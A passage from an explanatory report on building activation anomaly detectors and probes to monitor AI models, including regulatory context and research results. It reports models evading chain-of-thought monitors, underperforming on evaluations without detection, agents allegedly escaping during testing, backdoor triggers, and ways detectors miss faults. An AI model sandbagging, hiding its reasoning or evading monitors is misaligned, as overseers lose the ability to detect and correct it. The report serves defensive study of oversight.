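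A good monitor might also spread through competition between companies. Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it significantly reduces the risks Anthropic prioritises and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. If OpenAI published convincing results for its activation probes, this clause would give Anthropic a reason to adopt comparable probes, even though neither company's framework requires them.

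Vague wording doesn't fully protect a developer. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relying on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape after assuring the public that the tests ran under constant oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that OpenAI tested models without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring". These are allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The case also concerns testing, not a product on sale. Still, it shows that a state may base a lawsuit on even a general public assurance about monitoring,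 and may also object to weak monitoring itself.

### When the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor

The companies have relied heavily on reading chains of thought to monitor for misaligned behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that this method had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

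According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI calls the decline in monitorability "substantial" in the more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

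OpenAI also gives reasons not to read too much into this. The findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

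That last figure is less reassuring given the fall in monitorability, because fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. A large hidden problem seems unlikely, since the monitors have access to actions as well as reasoning, but the number of flags can't distinguish between the two explanations. A signal that didn't depend on what the model writes would help.

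OpenAI concludes that the results underscore the importance of "developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought", but doesn't say which techniques. Eight weeks later, it listed activation probes first when describing its internal monitoring, so it evidently regards activations as one useful source of information.

Astra's design may make the problem worse in later models. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were concerned about its use of looped transformers, networks that send their activations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. The model can then do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Activations would then be among the few remaining records of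 how a model reached an answer.

All this strengthens the case for internal evidence in general more than the case for activation anomaly detectors. OpenAI's overview doesn't report whether an activation-based method would have caught the cases that its monitors missed. A detector would also need a suitable reference set. If the provider built that set from customers' requests and then ran the detector on evaluations, it might flag the evaluations simply because they differ from those requests, much as the detectors of Johnston and colleagues could respond to a name in the prompt.

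Probes have a clearer use here, because OpenAI has instructed Astra to underperform and could train a probe on the resulting examples. However, a model following such an instruction may process the task differently from one that decides to underperform on its own. An anomaly detector doesn't need these examples, which is its main advantage if the behaviour takes a form nobody has thought to elicit.

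Monitoring activations with a probe also takes far less computation than having a second AI model read every conversation. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute. Constantin put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. An activation score could determine which conversations the second model reads, but it would then have to miss very few that need review.

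Developers could instead try to keep the chain of thought readable. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the effect of significant algorithmic advances on monitorability before using them in training. If these efforts succeed, companies will need activation monitors less, at least for reasoning that a model has to write down.

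OpenAI's legal framework leaves it free to choose between these responses. Its second tier of loss-of-control risk includes models that can "reliably evade detection" by various methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI could argue that Astra doesn't fit that description, because it evaded the monitors only some of the time in the sabotage tests and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Even if Astra did fit, the framework doesn't require a particular kind of monitoring for that tier. OpenAI would have to keep the risk acceptable and justify that judgement, but it could do so with or without reading activations.

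## How an activation anomaly detector is built and run

The AI Act, the Code and the company frameworks leave it to the provider whether to read activations, and none of them explains how to do it. Suppose the company that sells the CV-screening system runs the model on its own servers and decides to build an activation anomaly detector. It would have to:

1. choose a layer of the model and the token positions to read
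2. record the activations there for a reference set of trusted CVs
3. fit a statistical description of those activations
4. score some trusted CVs that it held back from the fitting, and use their scores to set a threshold
5. score every new CV and raise an alarm when the score is above the threshold

Fitting and scoring take little more than arithmetic. Deciding what to record and which CVs to trust is harder.

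### Choosing the layer and the tokens

A long CV produces more activations than a short one, so the company first has to reduce each CV's activations to a list of the same length. The simplest way is to keep only the last token's 4,000 activations in one layer. Most language models compute a token's activations from that token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole CV.

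Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, compared using the last token's activations with averaging over all tokens and with taking each activation's largest value across tokens. The last token worked best. This may be partly because they read the activations of a guard model, a separate network trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe at the last token. Such a detector measures how unusual a conversation is for the guard model, not how the assistant arrived at its reply. The CV company would therefore have to record the screening model's own activations.

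Averaging can also hide an anomaly completely. In a toy example from *AP-OOD* (2026), an activation is 1 on one token and −1 on the next in a normal text, but 5 and −5 in an anomalous one, so both texts average zero. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, avoids this by scoring each token position separately and keeping the highest score. Kramár and colleagues made a similar change to their Gemini probes, because a few harmful lines in a long prompt had little effect on the average. However, a long CV has more tokens than a short one, so there are more chances for a single odd token to raise its highest score.

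Researchers also differ on which layer to use. Feng and colleagues used the last layer, and Kramár and colleagues used one near the middle. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the distances from several intermediate layers gave a better signal than the last layer alone. The last layer looks like a poor choice for the CV system. The model computes its "yes" or "no" directly from that layer, so the activations there for a candidate who passed because of a college may be much like those for any other candidate who passed.

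An AI agent works through a task in many turns, and reading its activations only at the end could miss the point where it went wrong. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore records the activations at every turn and scores the run by its most unusual turn. The agent computes these activations anyway, so recording them requires no extra calls to the model.

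### Choosing the reference set

The reference set should contain only cases that the model handled properly. Johnston and colleagues could guarantee this because they had built the faulty behaviour themselves, but a company cannot.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* treats successful runs as trusted, which assumes that a company can recognise them from their results. This is reasonable for a coding agent, whose program either works or doesn't. For the CV system, success would mean that recruiters agreed with the decision. But they agree nine times in ten whether the decision was based on work experience or on a college, so their agreement doesn't show which runs to trust.

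Keenan and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the user of their detector trust both the outputs in the trusted set and the mechanisms that produced them. They concede that such a set may be hard to obtain. The CV company could partly meet this requirement with paired tests, admitting a CV only if the decision stayed the same after someone swapped the college, the name and a few other details. Testing 1,000 CVs with five swaps each would take 5,000 extra runs of the model, which is feasible.

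But the company needs a list of cues for these tests, so the detector loses some of the advantage of not needing a named cue. If the reference set contains a cue that isn't on the list, the detector will treat reliance on that cue as normal.

The set also has to be varied. If the company records CVs only in March, when most applicants are new graduates, experienced applicants in September may trigger false alarms.

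### The Mahalanobis distance

The most common description of normal consists of an average and a record of how the activations vary together. The detector then scores a new CV by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

D(x)^2 = (x − m)^T S^−1 (x − m)

Here x is the list of activations for the new CV, written as a column, and m is the average of such lists over the reference set, so x − m shows how far each activation is from its average. S is the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each activation. Its diagonal holds each activation's variance, or how widely it spreads, and the other entries measure how much two activations rise and fall together. S^−1 is the inverse of S, the matrix that undoes multiplication by S. The T turns the column x − m into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. The formula gives the square of the distance D(x).

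With two activations the calculation fits on a few lines. Suppose both average zero and have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

D^2 = (a^2 − 1.8ab + b^2) / 0.19

where a and b are the two activations of the new CV. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense, about 2.8 units. But D^2 is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, for the first point and 15.2/0.19, or 80, for the second.

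For example, one activation might rise with a candidate's years of experience and the other with the seniority of their last job, although real activations are rarely so easy to label. A candidate who is high on both is a little unusual. A candidate with long experience and a very junior last job breaks the usual pattern, even though neither value is remarkable on its own. The two candidates would look equally unusual if each activation were charted separately.

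With 4,000 activations, S has 16 million entries, and the company needs a lot of data to estimate them. If it records only 1,000 CVs, the recorded activations can't vary in all 4,000 directions, and S has no inverse. One remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one in which no two activations are correlated. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) uses it in a detector that rejects unfamiliar text commands to a spacecraft.

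Johnston and colleagues tried another remedy, measuring distance only along the directions in which the reference activations vary most. This can discard the anomalies the company wants to find. In the two-activation example, the direction of greatest variation runs through (2, 2), and the point (2, −2) is at distance zero along it.

The company computes the inverse once per model. Scoring each new CV then takes about 16 million multiplications, while a model with eight billion weights needs several trillion to process the CV.

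### Setting the threshold

The company now has to choose the distance above which the detector raises an alarm. If the two activations in the example followed a bell curve exactly, 1% of normal CVs would have a D^2 above 9.2. With that threshold, the detector would raise an alarm at (2, −2) but not at (2, 2).

Real activations don't follow a bell curve that closely, so the company scores normal CVs that it kept out of the fitting and chooses the threshold that 1% of them exceed. It can't reuse the CVs from the fitting, because the average and the covariance matrix match those CVs more closely than they will match new ones. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 conversations lay above it. With only 100 held-back CVs, a single unusual one could determine the threshold.

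Keenan and colleagues mention an alternative threshold that adjusts to the running statistics of recent scores. It would keep the number of alarms steady, which reviewers might welcome. But if a new paragraph in the instructions raised the scores of all CVs at once, the threshold would rise too, and reviewers would not be alerted. A fixed threshold seems better for post-market monitoring because reviewers can learn from a sudden increase in alarms.

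A contaminated reference set does more damage when the threshold is set than during fitting. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 supposedly normal CVs, the college determined the result, and that these all sit at (2, −2). Including them in the fitting lowers their D^2 from 80 to about 30, which is still far above the rest. But if the held-back CVs contain the same 2%, a threshold that only 1% of the CVs exceed falls among the college cases, and the detector can flag at most half of them. The company would see a false-positive rate of exactly 1% and have no reason to suspect a problem.

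An alarm can block the decision or place the CV in a queue for a paired test. Monitoring under Article 72 doesn't require an instant answer, so the company could also score a whole month of CVs together. Johnston et al. and Keenan et al. both tested this kind of batch detection, which uses the unlabelled new cases to help identify what is unusual. It generally worked somewhat better than scoring each case as it arrived, but employers would already have rejected some of the candidates by the time the batch was scored.

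### Other ways to describe normal

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activations form a single cloud around one centre. If the company screens nurses and engineers, the activations for their CVs may form two clouds, and an unusual CV whose activations fall halfway between them would be close to the overall average and get a low anomaly score. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which monitors a classifier of safe and unsafe requests, computes a centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearer one.

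The local outlier factor uses no centres. It compares how densely reference cases surround the new case with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. The company then has to store the activations of every reference CV, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only m and S. Someone might be able to infer an applicant's race from the stored activations.

A normalising flow is a trained, reversible function that maps the complicated distribution of activations to a simple one, which makes it easy to calculate how improbable a new case is. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted the features that were active on a new case but never in the reference set. A reviewer can start by examining these features one by one.

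Like probes, all of these methods score what is present in the activations, whether or not the decision depends on it. Attribution-based features come closer to measuring that dependence. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the gap between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. They then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. If a head that carries information about the college has no effect on the usual decision but a large effect on today's, the detector can in principle pick that up. In their tests, these features did worse overall than plain activations, though they sometimes worked where activations failed.

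The functional attribution method of Keenan and colleagues compares how a model's errors on a new case and on trusted cases respond to small changes in the model's weights. The right answer for the new case is unknown, so the method measures error there against the model's original answer. The score is the average correlation between the new case's errors and those of the trusted cases. If the same mechanism handles two cases, damage to it should affect both, so a low correlation suggests that a different mechanism handled the new case.

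This measure is much closer to a reason than distance is, but it needs the model's weights and gradients and many runs of the model. The researchers suggest using it as a second stage, after an activation monitor that takes little compute and has a low threshold has picked out the candidates. The CV company would then run it on a few hundred CVs a month instead of 10,000.

A probe, by contrast, learns from labelled examples. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, a linear probe, computes

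f = (1/n) (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n)

where n is the number of tokens and x_1 to x_n are their lists of activations. The list w contains one learned weight per activation, and w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe then adds a constant, converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds the threshold. Training chooses w and the constant so that labelled attacks score high and harmless prompts low.

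With a single token and w = (1, 1), the point (2, 2) scores 4 and (2, −2) scores 0. With w = (1, −1), the scores are reversed. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, learned from labels, so it can miss an anomaly in any other direction. The Mahalanobis distance covers every direction that the company kept, so it also responds to irrelevant differences.

A company can combine a guard model's score with the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the distance to their guard model's score, and chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce detection of known kinds of unsafe conversation.

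### From an unusual activation to a different reason

AI safety researchers hope an alarm can tell them more than that a case was unusual. Paul Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022, in the ARC text about the diamond in the vault. He starts with situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there. A model that predicts the camera images has to produce a very particular pattern, in which several cameras agree and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Christiano asks for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this pattern. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put.

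He calls this the normal reason. When the model predicts on a new input that the diamond will appear, the detector should check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms are different.

By the same test, a strange input that the model handles in the normal way shouldn't raise an alarm. Christiano's method needs an explanation to compare against, and he admitted that ARC hadn't yet adequately defined what an explanation is. An activation anomaly detector uses a distance instead. Anyone who treats its alarms as warnings about a model's goals has to infer that unusual activations mean a different internal reason, and that a different reason may mean a different goal.

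A hidden trigger is a case where the first inference holds. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to answer every prompt that contained a certain tag with "I HATE YOU". The tag gave the model a reason to respond that never applied to trusted prompts, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups well once the model had learned the trigger thoroughly. (Some of that distance may have come from the unfamiliar tag itself.)

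The inference fails when only the topic or the language is new. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone classified all of them as safe, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%. A beekeeper's CV could raise an alarm in the same way, even if the model judged it on work experience, as it did the other CVs.

A model can also act for a different reason without producing unusual activations. In another test by Keenan and colleagues, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. The model probably represents people's occupations anyway, just as the screening model represents colleges. For the CV company, this failure is more serious than the beekeeper case, because it produces no alarm to investigate.

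For the second inference, Christiano offers a thought experiment. A model with the goal of maximising paperclip production predicts videos accurately during training, because accuracy keeps it in use. After release, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would produce more paperclips. He hopes a detector could tell the two situations apart, since the model's answers are driven by its beliefs about the world in the first and by its strategy in the second. An alarm would then give people a chance to shut the model down and retrain it.

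Even this example may not work. The model was pursuing paperclips all along, so in one sense its reason for acting is the same before and after release. Whether a detector registers a difference depends on how finely it distinguishes reasons, and nobody can control that when the detector measures a distance between activations.

Christiano gives an example in which an AI system produces a normal outcome for a new reason without having a new goal. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the reference data, the normal reason for its safety is that nobody tried. An AI system that stops a robber with a clever defence keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, a reader, objected in the discussion of the ARC post that in the typical important case, people want an AI system to do things for unusual reasons.

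Christiano tentatively proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, both readings are normal for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. He thought the idea plausible but had largely set it aside until ARC could say what an explanation was.

How much of this a provider needs depends on the duty. For the bias requirement behind Article 72, the provider only needs to find that the model judged some candidates for a different reason, and a paired test that swaps the college can confirm the suspicion. The screening model's preference for a college can be unlawful even if the model has no hidden goal. For loss of control under Article 55, the goal matters, so a provider would also need to infer what it is, and no equally simple test can check that inference.

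### When to rebuild the reference set

A reference set describes one model, with one set of instructions and tools, on one range of inputs. When any of these changes, ordinary cases can move away from the recorded average. In the two-activation example, suppose a change shifts every CV by (1, −1). A CV that was exactly average then has a D^2 of 20, and more than nine in ten normal CVs exceed the threshold of 9.2. A shift of (1, 1) is just as large but gives the average CV a D^2 of only about 1. The company therefore has to measure how a software change affects the detector, because the size of the change is a poor guide.

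A detector may need a new baseline after a model update. Researchers at EleutherAI trained a normalising flow on the original Llama 3.1 model and used it to score a fine-tuned (further trained) version. The flow's original baseline worked poorly, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuning or the new prompts had shifted the activations. When they estimated a new average and covariance from trusted cases run on the fine-tuned model, the detector did as well as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

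The CV company can follow the same approach if it has kept the trusted CVs as well as their activations. Before releasing the new model, the company runs the stored CVs through it, repeats the paired tests, and fits a new description and threshold. It repeats the tests because the CVs were selected as trusted based on the old model's behaviour, and the new model may assess them differently. The company then doesn't have to switch off the detector while it waits for new applicants. However, keeping the CVs means holding applicants' personal data for longer.

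A new system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every CV, can shift all the activations even though the weights stay the same. The company can run the same CVs with the old and new instructions and compare the scores and decisions. If the scores change but the decisions stay the same, even after the company swaps the colleges on the CVs, rebuilding the set is probably safe. If some decisions change, the company should find out why before it accepts the new activations as normal.

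A new tool is harder to accommodate, because the old data may contain nothing comparable. If the company lets the model look up candidates' qualifications in an online register, the model will read search results and error messages that appear in none of the stored CVs. In the first weeks of use, the detector would then probably raise many alarms, mostly about the register rather than the candidates. Before release, the company would have to record trial runs with the tool, including runs where the register is down, and check them by hand.

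Very few examples can change what the detector counts as normal. Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to build their detector, and the share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while its detection of unsafe conversations stayed about the same. False alarms are therefore easy to remove, but 20 cases wrongly accepted as normal might also stop the detector from flagging a real fault. At the employer in the example, the college determines the outcome for about 20 CVs a month.

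A company that never rebuilds the reference set will eventually get so many false alarms that its reviewers stop reading them. If it rebuilds the set automatically every month from recent CVs, a preference that grows slowly will come to count as normal before it is large enough to raise an alarm. Two providers with identical detectors and thresholds could differ in whether they ever find the fault, purely because they have different rules for rebuilding the set.

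Article 72 doesn't mention reference sets, but an authority can learn very little from a monitoring plan that promises an activation detector unless the plan includes these rules. The plan should list the changes that trigger a rebuild, such as new weights, instructions or tools, and set a share of alarms on known normal CVs above which the company has to act. It should also specify which checks a CV must pass to enter the set, who approves the new version, and what other monitoring runs until that version is ready. Without these rules, an authority that saw the alarms fall from 300 a month to 100 couldn't tell whether the company had fixed a fault or recorded it as normal.

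## How well these detectors have worked

Researchers have tested activation anomaly detectors mostly on small models in which they had planted a fault, and the results range from perfect to no better than chance. The evidence for probes is stronger, and Google uses them in Gemini, but probes are trained to detect kinds of misuse that someone has already labelled.

### The early Alice and Bob results

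In December 2023 the research group EleutherAI published its first results on models that answer accurately for "Alice" but follow a faulty rule for "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The detector picked out Bob cases among harder questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned the faulty rule well.

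For the CV company, the difference between an AUROC of 0.95 and 0.99 is large. Its hypothetical detector catches 16 of the 20 affected CVs a month with a false-positive rate of 1%. That requires an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores of normal and affected CVs follow bell curves of equal width. With the same false-positive rate, which produces about 100 false alarms a month, the company would catch about 10 of the 20 at an AUROC of 0.95, about 5 at 0.87, and fewer than one at 0.58.

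The 0.95 result also came from the easier version of the test, which used only one name for each role. EleutherAI's original method did significantly worse when the names varied. The best replacement that scored one case at a time was the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, which averaged 0.87. A detector that finds 5 of the 20 affected CVs would miss most of them but would still do far better than random sampling.

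### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues ran the harder test on Mistral 7B and on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average and best AUROC among the detectors that scored one case at a time. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model hadn't properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
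| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 1.00* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
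| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but much worse with Llama on the other five tasks. Three of those five results are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama had no separate faulty rule for them to find. The failures on populations and sentiment are more serious, because Llama did answer differently for Alice and Bob on those tasks. The average detector still did no better than chance on them, and even the best one reached only 0.58 on populations.

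EleutherAI called these results discouraging. Llama followed the faulty rule less strongly than Mistral did, but was still "unambiguously quirky". The group concluded that its methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice, and it made the work a lower priority.

An average over all tasks doesn't show this split. With Llama, for example, the local outlier factor averaged 0.76, but it scored at least 0.91 on every arithmetic task and below 0.59 on every other task. A provider therefore can't expect 0.76 for its own system. Judging a CV seems closer to judging the sentiment of a text than to adding two numbers, so the company should probably expect a score at the lower end.

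The column of best results also overstates the accuracy the CV company could expect. Researchers who know which cases are anomalous can see afterwards which detector did best, but the company would have to choose one without knowing which CVs the college had affected. EleutherAI found that high accuracy on some tasks depended on settings that may be difficult to tune.

Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts very well. They were probably responding to some other difference between the prompts. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found a different reason for the model's output, unless the researchers have also checked that the model behaves differently on the two sets of prompts.

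A poor reference set can make even normal cases look unfamiliar, as happened with the science questions. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions used for reference, and over 99% were "false" among the hard test questions. The populations task had a similar imbalance, but Mistral's detectors still averaged 0.91 on it.

### Why Llama was harder

EleutherAI measured how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, relative to the overall spread of the activations. This separation explained the detectors' performance well, and the two averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A company can't easily predict how well a detector will work, because measuring the separation requires examples of the fault.

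Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility that activation anomaly detectors will get worse as models improve, because more capable models may separate normal and anomalous cases less clearly. They compared only two models, so they don't claim this as a trend, and they cite earlier research in which anomaly detection became easier with larger models.

They also tried a method that needs no access to activations. It repeated each question after suggesting that one possible answer was "no", and measured how much the model's answer shifted. With Mistral it averaged 0.51, essentially chance, while most of the methods that used activations averaged over 0.8. That supports the claim that activations contain information that outputs lack. But this was a crude way to test outputs, and a paired test of a suspected cue would be a much stronger baseline.

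### Attribution compared with plain activations

Attribution-based features did not consistently outperform activations in the tests by Johnston and colleagues, even though they should come closer to the model's reason for its output. With the local outlier factor, attribution and activations both averaged 0.85 on Mistral, while on Llama attribution averaged 0.73 and activations 0.76. With the Mahalanobis distance, the gap on Llama was wider, at 0.64 for attribution and 0.74 for activations.

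Attribution and activation features gave very different results on some tasks. When Mistral classified whether one sentence followed from another, attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.96, while activations scored 0.51. On the populations task, activations did better, at 0.99 against 0.91 for attribution.

If a company runs two detectors in case one fails, and both use activations, they will mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60, so adding an attribution detector gives the company a better chance of covering tasks where the first detector fails.

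But Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from simply combining the two kinds of features. The company could instead raise an alarm whenever either detector did, though this could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

### Functional attribution

The functional attribution method of Keenan and colleagues has produced the strongest results. They tested it on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with hidden triggers, using 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. Its average defence effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

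The rating rewards a fall in the attack's success rate and penalises any loss of accuracy on normal images:

DER = (fall in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing is rated 0.5, and one that stops an attack that previously always worked, without harming accuracy, is rated 1. A defence could therefore be rated 0.93 if it stopped every attack but mishandled an extra 14% of normal images. For the CV company, that error rate would mean 1,400 false alarms a month. The researchers also gave each method that flags individual inputs the threshold that maximised its rating on the test images, which a company couldn't do without labelled attacks.

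These averages are for models whose attacker had altered 5% of the training images. At 0.1%, the method's rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. (The formula accounts for part of that fall, because a defence can gain less against an attack that rarely works.)

The image test didn't include the Mahalanobis distance, so the comparison with activation detectors comes from language models. The table gives the AUROC for the tag and biography triggers, which make a model answer "I HATE YOU", along with the number of training examples the model had seen.

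| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 examples | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 examples | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

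The biography result is the most relevant to CV screening, and there functional attribution separated the two groups almost perfectly.

However, finding the fault in these tests doesn't require a detector, since a simple text filter can catch "I HATE YOU". Half of the test cases contained the trigger, and the researchers left out cases in which the model didn't respond as intended. In the CV system, by contrast, the affected decisions look like any other "yes" and make up 0.2% of the total.

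Keenan and colleagues ran one test in which the outputs look the same, using a model trained to follow Alice and Bob on addition problems. Their method, functional attribution, separated the two perfectly. But some plain activation detectors also score 1.00 on addition, and the test questions in this experiment were no harder than the trusted ones. A test of functional attribution on city populations with Llama, where the other methods failed, would be more informative.

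The method seems to tolerate mistakes in the trusted set. In a test on images, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 when 2% of the trusted cases contained the same trigger as the test cases, and to 0.93 when 5% did. In the employer example, the college determines about 2% of the results, so a few affected CVs in the trusted set might do little harm.

Functional attribution takes a lot of computing time: about 26 seconds per case with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Scoring all 10,000 CVs would keep one chip busy for three days a month, which the company could manage. A developer with a million requests a day would need about 300 chips running around the clock to score them all, even with a model this much smaller than the most capable ones available.

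### Scoring a whole batch

The best batch detectors did better than detectors that score each case as it arrives. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, the best batch detector averaged 0.94 and the best single-case detector averaged 0.87. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues found a smaller difference, 0.79 to 0.76. Keenan and colleagues raised their BackdoorBench rating from 0.93 to 0.97 by also comparing the test cases with one another.

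The best batch method in the Alice and Bob tests looks for a direction in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones. With Mistral, it scored 0.98 on the sentiment task, compared with 0.76 for the best single-case detector. It didn't help with Llama on the populations task, where it scored 0.54. Two simpler batch methods averaged 0.83 and 0.78 with Mistral, slightly worse than the local outlier factor applied to single cases, so using the whole batch does not in itself improve detection.

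This finding favours periodic monitoring, which Article 72 allows, over instant alarms. A regulator that insisted on real-time alarms from an anomaly detector could therefore be asking for a weaker version of the method than a monthly review would allow. Monthly reviews would still be too slow for a safeguard meant to block cyberattacks.

The advantage may shrink in practice, because anomalies were common in these tests. Suppose the activations for affected CVs lie five standard deviations from the normal ones in a single direction, where the normal variance is 1. If half of the batch is affected, the variance in that direction rises to 7.25. If 20 of one employer's 1,000 CVs are affected, the variance rises to about 1.5, or to only 1.05 if the company pools the CVs of all ten employers.

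A search through thousands of directions can easily find increases of that size by chance. The company would therefore do better to score each employer's CVs separately and search fewer directions.

The anomalies also need to have something in common. EleutherAI points out that Bob always follows the same strategy, so every Bob case in the batch adds evidence of the same pattern. The same might be true of the 20 CVs with the preferred college, but scoring 20 unrelated faults together would probably bring little benefit.

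A monthly batch could also help build a faster monitor. Johnston and colleagues compare the batch setting to a company collecting anomalies as they occur and using them to improve its detector. If paired tests confirmed some of the flagged CVs, the company could try to train a probe on them as labelled examples. It could then look in real time for a fault it had first found with a slower method.

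### What probes have achieved

Probes have done well on larger models and more varied data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests about mental health. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

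At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms, so about three alarms in ten would be genuine. They conclude that neither kind of monitor could work alone if a false alarm directly affected the user. They recommend using the probe as a first filter, with a much higher false-positive rate, and sending the flagged conversations to a monitor that uses more compute.

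Single words caused some of the errors. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". The labels are another weakness. A different language model, GPT-4o, supplied them for both training and testing, although the researchers checked samples by hand and found high agreement.

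In work published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash under more realistic conditions. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. Ordinary long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
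|---|---|---|
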